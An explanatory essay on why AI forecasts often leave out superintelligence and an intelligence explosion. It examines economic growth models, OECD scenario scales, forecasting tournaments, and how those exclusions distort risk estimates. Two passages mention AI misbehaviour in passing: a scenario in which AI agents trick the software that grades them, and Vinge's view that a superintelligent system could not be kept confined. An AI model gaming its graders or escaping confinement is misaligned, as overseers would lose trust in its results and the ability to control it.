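# Forecasts that leave out superintelligence: why they do it and what it does to risk estimates

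## What does it mean to leave superintelligence out of a forecast?

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how capable AI systems will become and how they will affect jobs, economic growth, security and human survival. Economists, governments, AI companies and professional forecasters all make them. Many of these forecasts exclude from the start the possibility that AI systems will take over the work of improving AI and so come to far exceed human ability, perhaps very quickly.

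A scope exclusion occurs when a forecaster leaves a recognised possibility out of a forecast, either by saying so or through the design of the exercise. The possibility left out is the excluded scenario, and the resulting figure is the in-scope estimate. That estimate can be careful and correct for the possibilities it covers and still mislead someone who takes it for the whole risk.

### Good's argument

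The idea of runaway machine intelligence goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought its value would be enormous but that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant.

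Researchers now use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is roughly Good's ultraintelligent machine. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, and so progress accelerates.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, who quotes Good's passage without the proviso about docility, rebuilt the argument as a chain:

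1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, before long.
2. If there is, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after.
3. If that happens, superintelligence will follow soon after.

Chalmers defined superintelligence as a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His time limits are loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of interest in building such systems, or deliberate prevention. Because the argument has separate steps, someone can accept human-level AI, and even AI somewhat better than any human, and still reject the last step, which depends on an intelligence explosion.

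### Superintelligence without an explosion, and the reverse

Superintelligence and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, though people often talk about them as one event. A forecaster who excludes one may therefore still allow for the other.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) rightly argues that steady exponential growth in machine intelligence is often too slow to count as an explosion. He points out that a thousandfold increase would take twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years (ten doublings), and almost 350 years if it grew 2 percent a year. But the twenty-year path would still produce machines far more intelligent than any human, if a number can measure intelligence at all. Recursive improvement is also only one of the four routes to superintelligence that Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe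 in *From AGI to ASI*.

Recursive self-improvement could also start and then stall. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), uses the term even for cases where humans still do almost all the work or where the gains "quickly fizzle out". He lists several limits that could stop progress early, including those of silicon chips, neural networks, the available training data, and the system the process started from. He also doubts that developers can shrink the time each round of improvement takes towards zero. If that time has a minimum, growth speeds up for a while, settles into a fast but steady exponential, and eventually flattens. Thorstad's example is world population, which grew so quickly in the twentieth century that a 1960 model projected it would reach infinity in 2026. The United Nations' 2019 projection levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

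The loop might also fall short by making AI faster or cheaper rather than more intelligent. Chalmers gives an example in which human-level AI systems design computer chips, and each doubling of chip speed takes them two years of their own subjective time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the infinite series adds up to four years, though physical limits would stop the process well before then. The designers would become extremely fast but, on Chalmers's definitions, no more intelligent. Ord makes a similar complaint about recent economic models, which mostly track how cheaply AI can do research at a human level. He calls what they describe an "efficiency explosion", or a labour explosion. As an illustration, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the benchmark model implies that some number of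 first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

A scope note that only says a forecast excludes "an intelligence explosion" leaves much of the scope unclear, because the term has no fixed threshold. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, reserve it for a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats some version of the feedback loop as already running, since AI companies report that AI speeds up their research. It counts the loop as a software-driven explosion only if progress keeps accelerating with no growth in computing power or human researchers. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines the term by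 exponential growth in capabilities, which depends heavily on how capabilities are measured. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard chess rating, but because Elo is logarithmic, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially.

### Forecasts, conditional forecasts and scenario sets

A forecast gives a probability or a quantity for something in the future. A good one comes with a resolution rule, set beforehand, for deciding whether the event happened. The meaning of the number depends on which possibilities the forecaster took into account.

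Suppose a family wants to know whether it will reach the airport by nine. The main road is open on 80 percent of mornings. The family arrives on time 95 percent of the time when the road is open and 10 percent of the time when it is closed. The 95 percent figure is a conditional forecast because it applies only if a stated condition holds, in this case that the road is open. An unconditional forecast weights every possibility by its probability, which here gives 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78, or a 22 percent chance of being late. Someone who mistook the conditional forecast for an unconditional one would put that chance at 5 percent.

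A scenario set describes possible futures for planning, usually without probabilities. The family might write down what it would do if the road is open, if the road is closed, and if the car won't start. These scenarios can be very useful, but they don't show how likely the family is to miss its flight, and they may not cover everything that could happen.

Published work on AI mixes these forms. Chan and colleagues, for instance, write that AI progress would become ten times faster within about 1.5 years of full automation of AI research, if the returns to research effort stayed at recently estimated levels and no other bottlenecks emerged. This forecast depends on some demanding conditions, so a headline like "AI progress to speed up tenfold" would attribute to them a prediction they did not make.

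Good's article contains both forms. The argument about machines designing machines is conditional: if someone builds an ultraintelligent machine, an explosion follows. Good also judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against Good's sense of timing but is little evidence for or against the conditional argument, because the condition has never been met.

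### Five ways a possibility drops out

Forecasters can exclude superintelligence or an intelligence explosion in at least five ways:

- A declared scope note: the forecaster states that the forecast does not cover it.
- A model whose equations cannot produce it: growth stays slow or steady whatever numbers go in.
- A scale or menu of answers that stops below it: the highest option on offer describes something weaker.
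- A time horizon that ends before it: the forecast stops at a year by which the forecaster does not expect it.
- Silence: the document neither mentions it nor gives a reason for leaving it out.

A scope note is the easiest of these to spot, because it is there on the page. Exclusion by equation is much harder to see, and a standard growth model shows how it happens. Ord sets out a formula that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

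dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, and β is above 0 because ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology. If the number of researchers is constant, that rate is proportional to A^(−β), which shrinks as A rises, so the model cannot produce even exponential growth, let alone an explosion.

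If AI systems do the research, the research workforce, L, becomes the amount of computing power, C, multiplied by the AI's efficiency, which is A. Substituting L = C · A turns the last factor into A^(1+λ−β). If λ is larger than β, that exponent is above 1 and growth accelerates, even if C stays constant.

Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5. By the time A has risen sixteenfold, the growth rate in the model with a fixed human workforce has fallen to a quarter of its starting value, while in the model with AI researchers it has risen by about 74 percent. The two models differ only in whether they count AI systems as researchers. A forecaster could run the human-only model ten thousand times, varying every input, and see growth slow down in every run. Those results would not be evidence against an explosion, because the modeller ruled one out before the first run.

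A forecast can also leave out superintelligence by predicting AI progress on a scale that cannot represent it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a "time horizon", which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes half the time. Ord notes that METR's tasks go up to only 16 hours, and that METR itself warns against using the current version to estimate anything longer. More tasks would not entirely fix this. Ord argues that an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work in the benchmark, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. These limits matter when forecasters use the scale to predict the future of AI, but they do not make METR's measure faulty for its own purpose.

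Whether a forecast's time horizon justifies leaving out superintelligence depends on when the forecaster expects it to arrive. In 2010 Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at more than half. Someone with those views could reasonably have left superintelligence out of a forecast for 2030, but would have needed a separate argument to leave it out of a forecast for 2100.

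### "We did not study this", "we think this is unlikely", "this will not happen"

Silence is the hardest exclusion to interpret, because it fits three quite different claims about the excluded scenario.

At its weakest, leaving superintelligence out of a forecast means only that it was not studied. That alone is no evidence of how likely superintelligence is. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that, if current trends hold until AI research effort equals human research effort, AI research effort would keep growing by at least 25 times a year. They do not estimate how much faster it would grow once AI systems become more capable than humans, but they write that "it could be much faster", so it would be wrong to read the missing estimate as zero.

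Calling superintelligence unlikely is a claim about probability, and it needs reasons. Thorstad gives several, including that good ideas become harder to find and that a single bottleneck is enough to slow a whole process. He concludes that the singularity hypothesis warrants "very low credence". But even a very low probability of an enormous harm can make up a large part of the total risk.

Claiming that superintelligence will not happen goes much further than omitting it from a forecast, and serious writers seldom fully commit to that claim. Thorstad comes close when he writes that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". He is rejecting the specific hypothesis that a sustained period of accelerating growth will end with machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and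 he allows that some weaker economic claims deserve serious consideration. It would be a mistake to cite him as showing that AI will never far exceed human intelligence more gradually.

A risk estimate that leaves out superintelligence automatically equals the whole risk only if the forecaster believes superintelligence will not happen. A forecaster who calls it unlikely should still give readers some idea of how unlikely it is and how bad the outcome would be. If a forecaster gives no opinion, readers can't infer one from the consensus of the field, because the field has no consensus. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* describes AI researchers as divided on whether recursive improvement and an intelligence explosion are possible at all.

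Nuclear engineers call the general problem completeness uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about sources of risk that an analysis leaves out. Reactor analyses have such omissions too, but their estimates can still be good guides to the total risk if what they omit is rare enough or mild enough. The same could be true of forecasts that leave out superintelligence.

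## Which forecasts leave it out, and by what means?

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses an economic model whose equations rule out an intelligence explosion, as the economists who built it acknowledge. They use the model to estimate what AI could do to output, wages and jobs in the United States by 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper in September 2026. Charles Jones, one of the economists, introduced the 1995 formula for technological progress described above.

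### A model without the feedback loop

The model divides the economy into tasks, and AI can affect only the cognitive ones, meaning those in management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ about 62 percent of workers. The modellers choose how many of these tasks AI can handle, how widely firms use it, how much it raises productivity, how often it replaces workers outright, and how many new tasks it creates for people.

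They work through three scenarios. By 2030 AI plays a part in 4 percent of the economy's tasks in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. The results for 2030 are:

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDP above the no-AI path | 0% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
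| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Even the extreme scenario is far from superintelligence, since AI in 2030 only slightly more than doubles productivity on the tasks it affects. Korinek and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, based on people's conversations with Anthropic's Claude, that already put the gain at about fivefold, although field trials found much smaller gains.

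AI also speeds up research in the model, but only a little. Research uses a share of GDP, and producing GDP takes physical as well as cognitive work. More of one can only partly make up for a shortage of the other. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent above its no-AI path, so research effort is also 32 percent higher. Because ideas get harder to find, even a permanent increase of that size would eventually raise the stock of ideas by only about 10 percent, and that would take decades. By 2030 the stock is 0.6 percent higher.

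The modellers also leave out the feedback loop that would allow an intelligence explosion. They fix AI's path in advance, so research makes human workers more productive but does not make AI more capable or automate more tasks. Korinek and colleagues say that any gains from recursive self-improvement are in effect "hard-coded" into that path. Someone who expects an explosion could therefore enter a steeper path and see the effect on wages and jobs, but could not use the model to judge whether to expect one.

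The physical bottleneck also limits what AI can do to the economy. If AI did every cognitive task in every firm for free, and every displaced worker found a job in the remaining occupations, the model's equations, with innovation set aside, give a GDP between five and six times its no-AI level. A more capable AI could not raise GDP further, because the physical work would still need people. That assumption may be reasonable for the next few years. It is less reasonable over a longer period, because a superintelligent AI would presumably be good at designing robots to do the physical work.

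Korinek and colleagues state most of these limits in their introduction, which comes closer to a proper statement of scope than anything in the other forecasts here. They write that "the model cannot generate the singularities" of an earlier paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones, and that their innovation effects are "likely a lower bound". That bound covers only the innovation effects, which add well under 1 percent to labour productivity in every scenario. It does not mean that GDP will rise by at least 32 percent, or even by at least 1.6 percent.

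They also list catastrophic risks among the forces they omit, along with political economy, business cycles and possible disruption of financial markets, and warn that all of these could be important in any scenario. The highest overall unemployment rate in the table, 11.9 percent, is therefore not a worst case, because it comes from a scenario in which AI displaces many workers and nothing else goes badly wrong.

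A forecast also leaves out whatever happens after its end date. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, largely because they do not model rapid progress in robotics. That is a sensible reason to stop, but by then the economy in their extreme scenario is growing by more than 15 percent a year, and almost all of the difference between the scenarios has appeared since 2027.

### Scales that stop at human level

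Other forecasters mention superintelligence but have no way to measure it. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It scores AI in each scenario on nine OECD indicators, including language, problem solving, creativity and physical manipulation. Each indicator runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The OECD put the best systems of late 2024 at 2 or 3.

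In the scenario where progress accelerates, AI reaches 5 on seven indicators and 4 on the two for physical manipulation and robots. Hobbs and colleagues then add two "speculative" variants. AGI scores 5 on every indicator, and superintelligence scores ">5" on seven and 5 on the two physical ones.

Hobbs and colleagues partly include superintelligence, so it would be unfair to cite their paper as one that ignores it. They describe how it might come about, including through AI systems that do more of the research. Some of the experts they consulted thought it plausible by 2030, and they conclude that the evidence is too weak to dismiss any of their scenarios. But their score of ">5" covers both a system slightly better than people and one as far beyond them as Chalmers's superintelligence, so it doesn't show how far superintelligence might go. Hobbs and colleagues also decline to assign probabilities,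 which leaves out how likely it is.

The OECD tied its indicators to human abilities so that policymakers could judge what role AI might play in education and work, and a scale that stops at human level suits that purpose. Such a scale is less suited to assessing danger, but the OECD reports that the scenarios contributed to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The paper's trend figures also have a ceiling. Hobbs and colleagues extrapolate METR's time horizons, and their accelerating scenario assumes that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes seven months, which is the trend they report for software tasks, infinitely many doublings would take 7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + ... = 70 months. As in Chalmers's example of the chip designers, something would stop the process well before infinity, but the assumption still implies explosive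 growth. This is hard to see from the published results, which end in mid-2030 and give the task length for six of the seven kinds of task only as more than one month.

A questionnaire can cut off the top of the range in the same way. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from routine business emails to a Nobel-level scientific discovery, which 39 percent expected by 2030. They converted the answers into a share of knowledge work, with all eight tasks counting as 95 percent. On this question, someone who expects AI to match a Nobel laureate gets the same score as someone who expects it to far surpass every laureate.

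### Growth forecasts that hold AI still

An exclusion is much easier to miss when it consists of a few ordinary-looking inputs. Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The economist Tom Cunningham offers one explanation for the low end in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), arguing that Daron Acemoglu, like Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, effectively assumes that AI will not improve.

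*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists the inputs to each forecast it covers, so readers can check whether and how that forecast leaves out superintelligence. Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) starts from an estimate that AI could affect 20 percent of US tasks. It then assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks, and that AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost of each. After adjusting for labour's share of total costs, it forecasts that total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) will rise by at most 0.71 percent over the decade.

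Cunningham's criticism fits this calculation well. The 23 percent allows time for AI to spread, but nothing in the list allows for AI that can do more tasks, or do them much better, in 2034 than in 2024. Acemoglu makes only one further adjustment, which lowers the estimate to 0.53 percent because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn.

Holding these inputs fixed greatly affects the estimate. Korinek and colleagues use the same kind of approximation, in which the productivity gain is the labour share, times the share of tasks AI can affect, times how widely people use it on those tasks, times the gain from each use. Their modest scenario gives 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30, or about 0.7 percent, almost exactly Acemoglu's figure, though they reach it by 2030. In their extreme scenario, the same formula gives 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80, or about 14 percent, which is twenty times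 larger because AI is better and more people use it.

Cunningham's criticism applies to only one of Aghion and Bunel's two estimates. That estimate revises Acemoglu's inputs in light of other recent studies and gives a median of 0.68 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. The other assumes that AI will raise productivity as much as earlier technologies did, which gives 0.8 points a year if AI resembles the digital wave of the 1990s and early 2000s and 1.3 points if it resembles electricity in 1920s Europe. Electricity and computers both improved a great deal as they spread, so this estimate allows for better AI. But the comparison leaves out superintelligence, since electricity never automated the invention of better electrical machines.

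Other economists have used Acemoglu's framework in forecasts for Europe. Misch and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund kept his 23 percent and 27 percent figures but sensibly shortened the horizon to five years because, in Cunningham's summary, the framework does not capture long-term transformational effects. Briggs and Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated about 1.5 extra percentage points of annual growth, much more than Acemoglu did, but they also assumed that AI could manage tasks only up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty.

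The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, is a partial exception because it assumes that AI will improve. In its projection, labour-cost savings from AI rise from about 25 percent now to 40 percent over the coming decades. But by 2075, when the projection ends, AI has raised GDP by only 3.7 percent. These figures leave little room for human-level AI in the next half-century, let alone superintelligence.

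An economist can believe in very capable AI and still forecast modest growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) bases this case on the O-ring theory, which holds that the most fragile or hardest-to-replace part of a process limits the speed of the whole. Even if AI made all software free, growth would still be limited by the parts of the economy that aren't software.

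This is a serious argument, but it probably can't support the lowest forecasts by itself. Korinek and colleagues' model has a strong bottleneck of this kind, yet free cognitive work still raises GDP more than fivefold once workers have moved to other jobs. To get below 1 percent in a decade, a forecaster also has to assume slow adoption, much tighter bottlenecks, or AI that stays roughly as good as it is now. Economists as a group don't dismiss faster progress either. Those surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave an exceptionally rapid scenario a 14 percent chance.

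### Forecasts that include it

Some forecasters treat the possibility of superintelligence as a central question. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) built their scenarios around two uncertainties. One is whether AI that automates research drives rapid growth in capabilities or progress levels off. The other is whether one dominant actor or several competing ones control advanced AI. They arrived at five scenarios with two endings each. In *The future of AI*, their think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, describes these as running "from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion".

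Even at the slow end of that range, a forecast that leaves out superintelligence can include plenty of risk. In the Plateau scenario, developers run short of good training data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. In one ending, useful and affordable AI spreads through daily life. In the other, a research collective strips the safeguards from a freely available model, and automated attacks overwhelm shops, logistics networks and local governments.

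The Centre chose its scenarios partly to provoke thought, so the number that involve rapid progress doesn't indicate how likely rapid progress is. The same caution applies to the UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, in which AI progress has "taken off" in one of three technological trajectories.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) goes further and follows one detailed story all the way to superhuman AI. The group calls the story its best guess and finds it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. It drew on trend extrapolations, war games and expert feedback. A single story can show how one development might lead to another, which a score of ">5" cannot. But every added detail makes the exact story less likely, and without a probability, readers can't tell how much weight the group gives to slower futures. The group has since built the AI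 Futures Model, a simulation in which automating AI research speeds up further AI progress. The simulation calculates this feedback, which Korinek and colleagues enter by hand.

Economic models can include very fast growth too. GATE, a model from the research institute Epoch AI, combines the computing power used to develop AI, the automation of tasks and the production of new ideas. It also lets the economy reinvest in computing, and this investment may exceed 10 percent of world output. With the default settings in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of useful tasks. Growth above 30 percent, Epoch's threshold for "explosive", requires automating roughly 50 to 70 percent of them.

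Someone can build a model that can produce explosive growth without predicting that growth. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, as saying that he does not expect US growth to average 30 percent a year over the next ten years, even though the model gives that result for some reasonable inputs. Erdil thinks such growth would take longer to arrive, and he is unsure how far to trust the model.

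## Why do forecasters set it aside?

Many of the reasons for leaving superintelligence out of a forecast are methodological, and would apply even if the forecaster thought superintelligence was fairly likely. Some forecasters also think it is too unlikely to matter, or a distraction from more urgent policy problems, but those are claims about AI and politics. Most of the methodological reasons are good reasons not to give a precise number, but few of them justify not mentioning the subject.

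### Vinge's prediction barrier

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the best-known argument that forecasting stops working at superintelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence a singularity, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He had seen the problem in science fiction, where writers who extrapolated carefully kept reaching a future they couldn't imagine, sooner each time. In a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he described events beyond that point "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm".

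Superintelligence is hard for forecasters to model. An economic model relies on patterns such as how quickly firms adopt new tools and how workers respond to wages, and those patterns come from a world that people run. If something far more intelligent than people made most of the decisions, there would be little reason to expect those patterns to hold, and more data from before that change wouldn't help much.

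But the argument applies only to what happens after superintelligence arrives, not to whether or when it arrives, and Vinge answered both of those questions. He wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, and Vinge (2010) stood by those dates. He also wrote that if it were never going to happen, computer hardware might start improving more slowly in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work.

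Vinge did not treat the world after superintelligence as completely unknowable. He named human extinction as one possible outcome and argued that people could not keep a superintelligent system confined for long. Similarly, a novice playing a chess grandmaster can predict who will win without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. Forecasting superintelligence is somewhat harder, because everyone knows that the grandmaster wants to win, while people disagree about what a superintelligent system would want. That disagreement is a reason to consider a wide range of outcomes, including very bad ones.

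Vinge also had a practical reason for sometimes setting the singularity aside. He said in the later talk that long-term planning is of little use if the singularity happens but could matter a great deal if it doesn't. That is a good reason to exclude it from some decisions. Suppose a city is choosing between two sea walls that cost the same and would both be useless if a singularity happens. A 60 percent chance of a singularity cuts the expected benefit of each wall by 60 percent, so the city can ignore it when choosing between them. But the city has to consider that chance when deciding whether to build a wall at all, or when estimating how likely it is to still exist in 2100.

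The future can still look dangerous in a forecast that sets superintelligence aside. The Long Now Foundation (2007) summarised a scenario from Vinge's talk in which environmental stress that a singularity might have relieved pushes countries back into nuclear confrontation, and humanity eventually dies out. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) recommended preparing several credible scenarios instead of one grand projection, and admitting that they do not cover every surprise.

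### No reference class

Forecasters usually start with a reference class, a group of similar past events that shows how often something happens. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the example of natural plagues. Several centuries of records suggest about a 20 percent chance of a major plague by 2100. In a 2022 tournament, experts put the chance at 8 percent and superforecasters, who have unusually good records on short-range questions, put it at 4 percent. Alexander considers both figures reasonable because medicine has improved. The two groups mostly agreed when they had clear data, but began to disagree about things that had never happened.

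Superintelligence has never happened before, so no data set shows which reference class is right, yet the choice largely determines the forecast. Someone who compares it with earlier excitement about AI, or with the internet's effect on economic growth, will expect modest change. Vinge compared it with the rise of humans among the other animals, which suggests that almost everything will change.

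Estimates of such unfamiliar risks can also be very unstable. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), one reader pointed to a survey by the institute in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the researchers, but thought it probably affected the tournament's participants less. Even so, a careful forecaster might hesitate to publish a figure as precise as "2.4 percent". Economists have a further reason to hesitate, because much of the most respected work in their field measures the effects of past events.

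When a report leaves out a risk, anyone who adds up the risks in it will treat the missing one as zero, which is a much more precise estimate than most forecasters would defend. A forecaster who can't choose between 0.1 percent and 10 percent can give that range instead, which is embarrassingly wide but accurately shows how little anyone knows.

### Questions that nobody can score

Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy with a scoring rule, often the Brier score. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) defines it for yes-or-no questions as 2 × (1 − f)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Someone who forecasts a 90 percent chance of rain scores 0.02 if it rains and 1.62 if it doesn't. The rule is "proper", meaning that forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they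 believe.

Extinction breaks this rule. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of extinction is p but reports q. The penalty is 2q² if humanity survives and 2(1 − q)² if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is:

2(1 − p)q² + 2p(1 − q)²

This is lowest when q equals p, so forecasters score best by reporting what they believe. But nobody will be around to apply a penalty after extinction, which removes the second term. The remaining term is lowest when q is zero, whatever the forecaster believes, so someone who cared only about their score should always call extinction impossible. Karger and his co-authors prefer a logarithmic rule for such risks, ln(f), under which anyone who calls an event impossible scores minus infinity if it happens. That is a good way to discourage overconfidence about most rare events, but it has the same problem with extinction.

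Humanity's survival would also be weak evidence about which forecaster was right. If one forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 3 percent and another at 0.4 percent, and humanity survives, their Brier penalties are 0.0018 and 0.00003. Survival favours the lower forecast by only 0.996 to 0.97, barely better than even.

Reciprocal scoring is meant to avoid this problem by scoring forecasters on something organisers can check immediately. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose recruiting people with strong forecasting records, dividing them into separate groups, and asking each person to predict the median forecast of the other group. Closer predictions earn bigger prizes. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and answer honestly, the best strategy is to do the same.

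Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They would win if they all researched the question and said 500 million, but also if they all lazily said zero. Saying zero stops working if Anna always does the research, the others know that someone will, and everyone expects careful researchers to reach the same answer.

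Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people, who answered ten questions about COVID-19 cases, the weather, oil prices and the like, less than four weeks ahead. They told one group that Brier scores would decide the prizes, a second group that prizes depended on how close their answers came to those of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a control group that accuracy would not affect the prizes. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring on a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates.

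This is encouraging evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but much weaker evidence that the method works for superintelligence, because the test used familiar subjects with plenty of data. Karger and colleagues' mathematical argument also depends on each forecaster getting independent information that is right on average. If everyone is wrong in the same direction, for example because they all ignore superintelligence, the groups could still predict each other very well and win their prizes.

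Karger and colleagues discuss several related weaknesses, including collusion and the incentive for a forecaster to ignore important information that the other group probably doesn't have. Their remedy for the second is to use large teams. If each of 50 people independently has a 10 percent chance of finding the information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. That works for an obscure fact, but not for an argument that the other group has heard and rejected. A forecaster who finds such an argument convincing still scores better by predicting that the others won't.

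### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute asked these questions anyway in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), which was written with the institute. Over four stages, they made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and revised both in teams. The institute used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030 and gave prizes for good explanations.

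The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Hadshar reports these median forecasts for AI as the cause:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
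| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The tournament had no question about whether or when superintelligence would arrive, as Astral Codex Ten points out. But its risk figures didn't exclude superintelligence, because the questions covered AI catastrophes of every kind. Some of the teams' written arguments mentioned AI systems that improve themselves. The tournament can't show how much of the 0.38 percent or the 3 percent comes from superintelligence.

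Its figures also show how much leaving out one risk can change the total. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 were 0.38 percent for AI, 0.074 percent for nuclear war, about 0.012 percent for pathogens and 0.0043 percent for non-human causes such as asteroids. These add up to about 0.47 percent, four-fifths of it from AI. If the institute had left AI out because the number was too uncertain, the total would have been about 0.09 percent. The institute also asked separately about extinction from any cause, and the median answer was 1 percent. Medians for individual causes don't have to add up to the median for all causes, but the gap suggests that the superforecasters may have allowed for dangers that weren't on the list.

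People who were better at predicting other participants' answers, as measured by their reciprocal scores, tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088 percent. But there isn't enough evidence that people with higher reciprocal scores are more accurate about the distant future. Superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

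The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, shorter-range ones that now have answers. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. The institute found no significant correlation between people's short-range accuracy and their views on long-term risks, so the experts' smaller error on AI progress doesn't show that they are also right about extinction.

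Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did little to change either side's views. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of embarrassing feedback. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was. The tournament showed that forecasters can give probabilities for outcomes nobody can score, which answers the claim that such questions can't be asked, but it didn't show that those probabilities are accurate.

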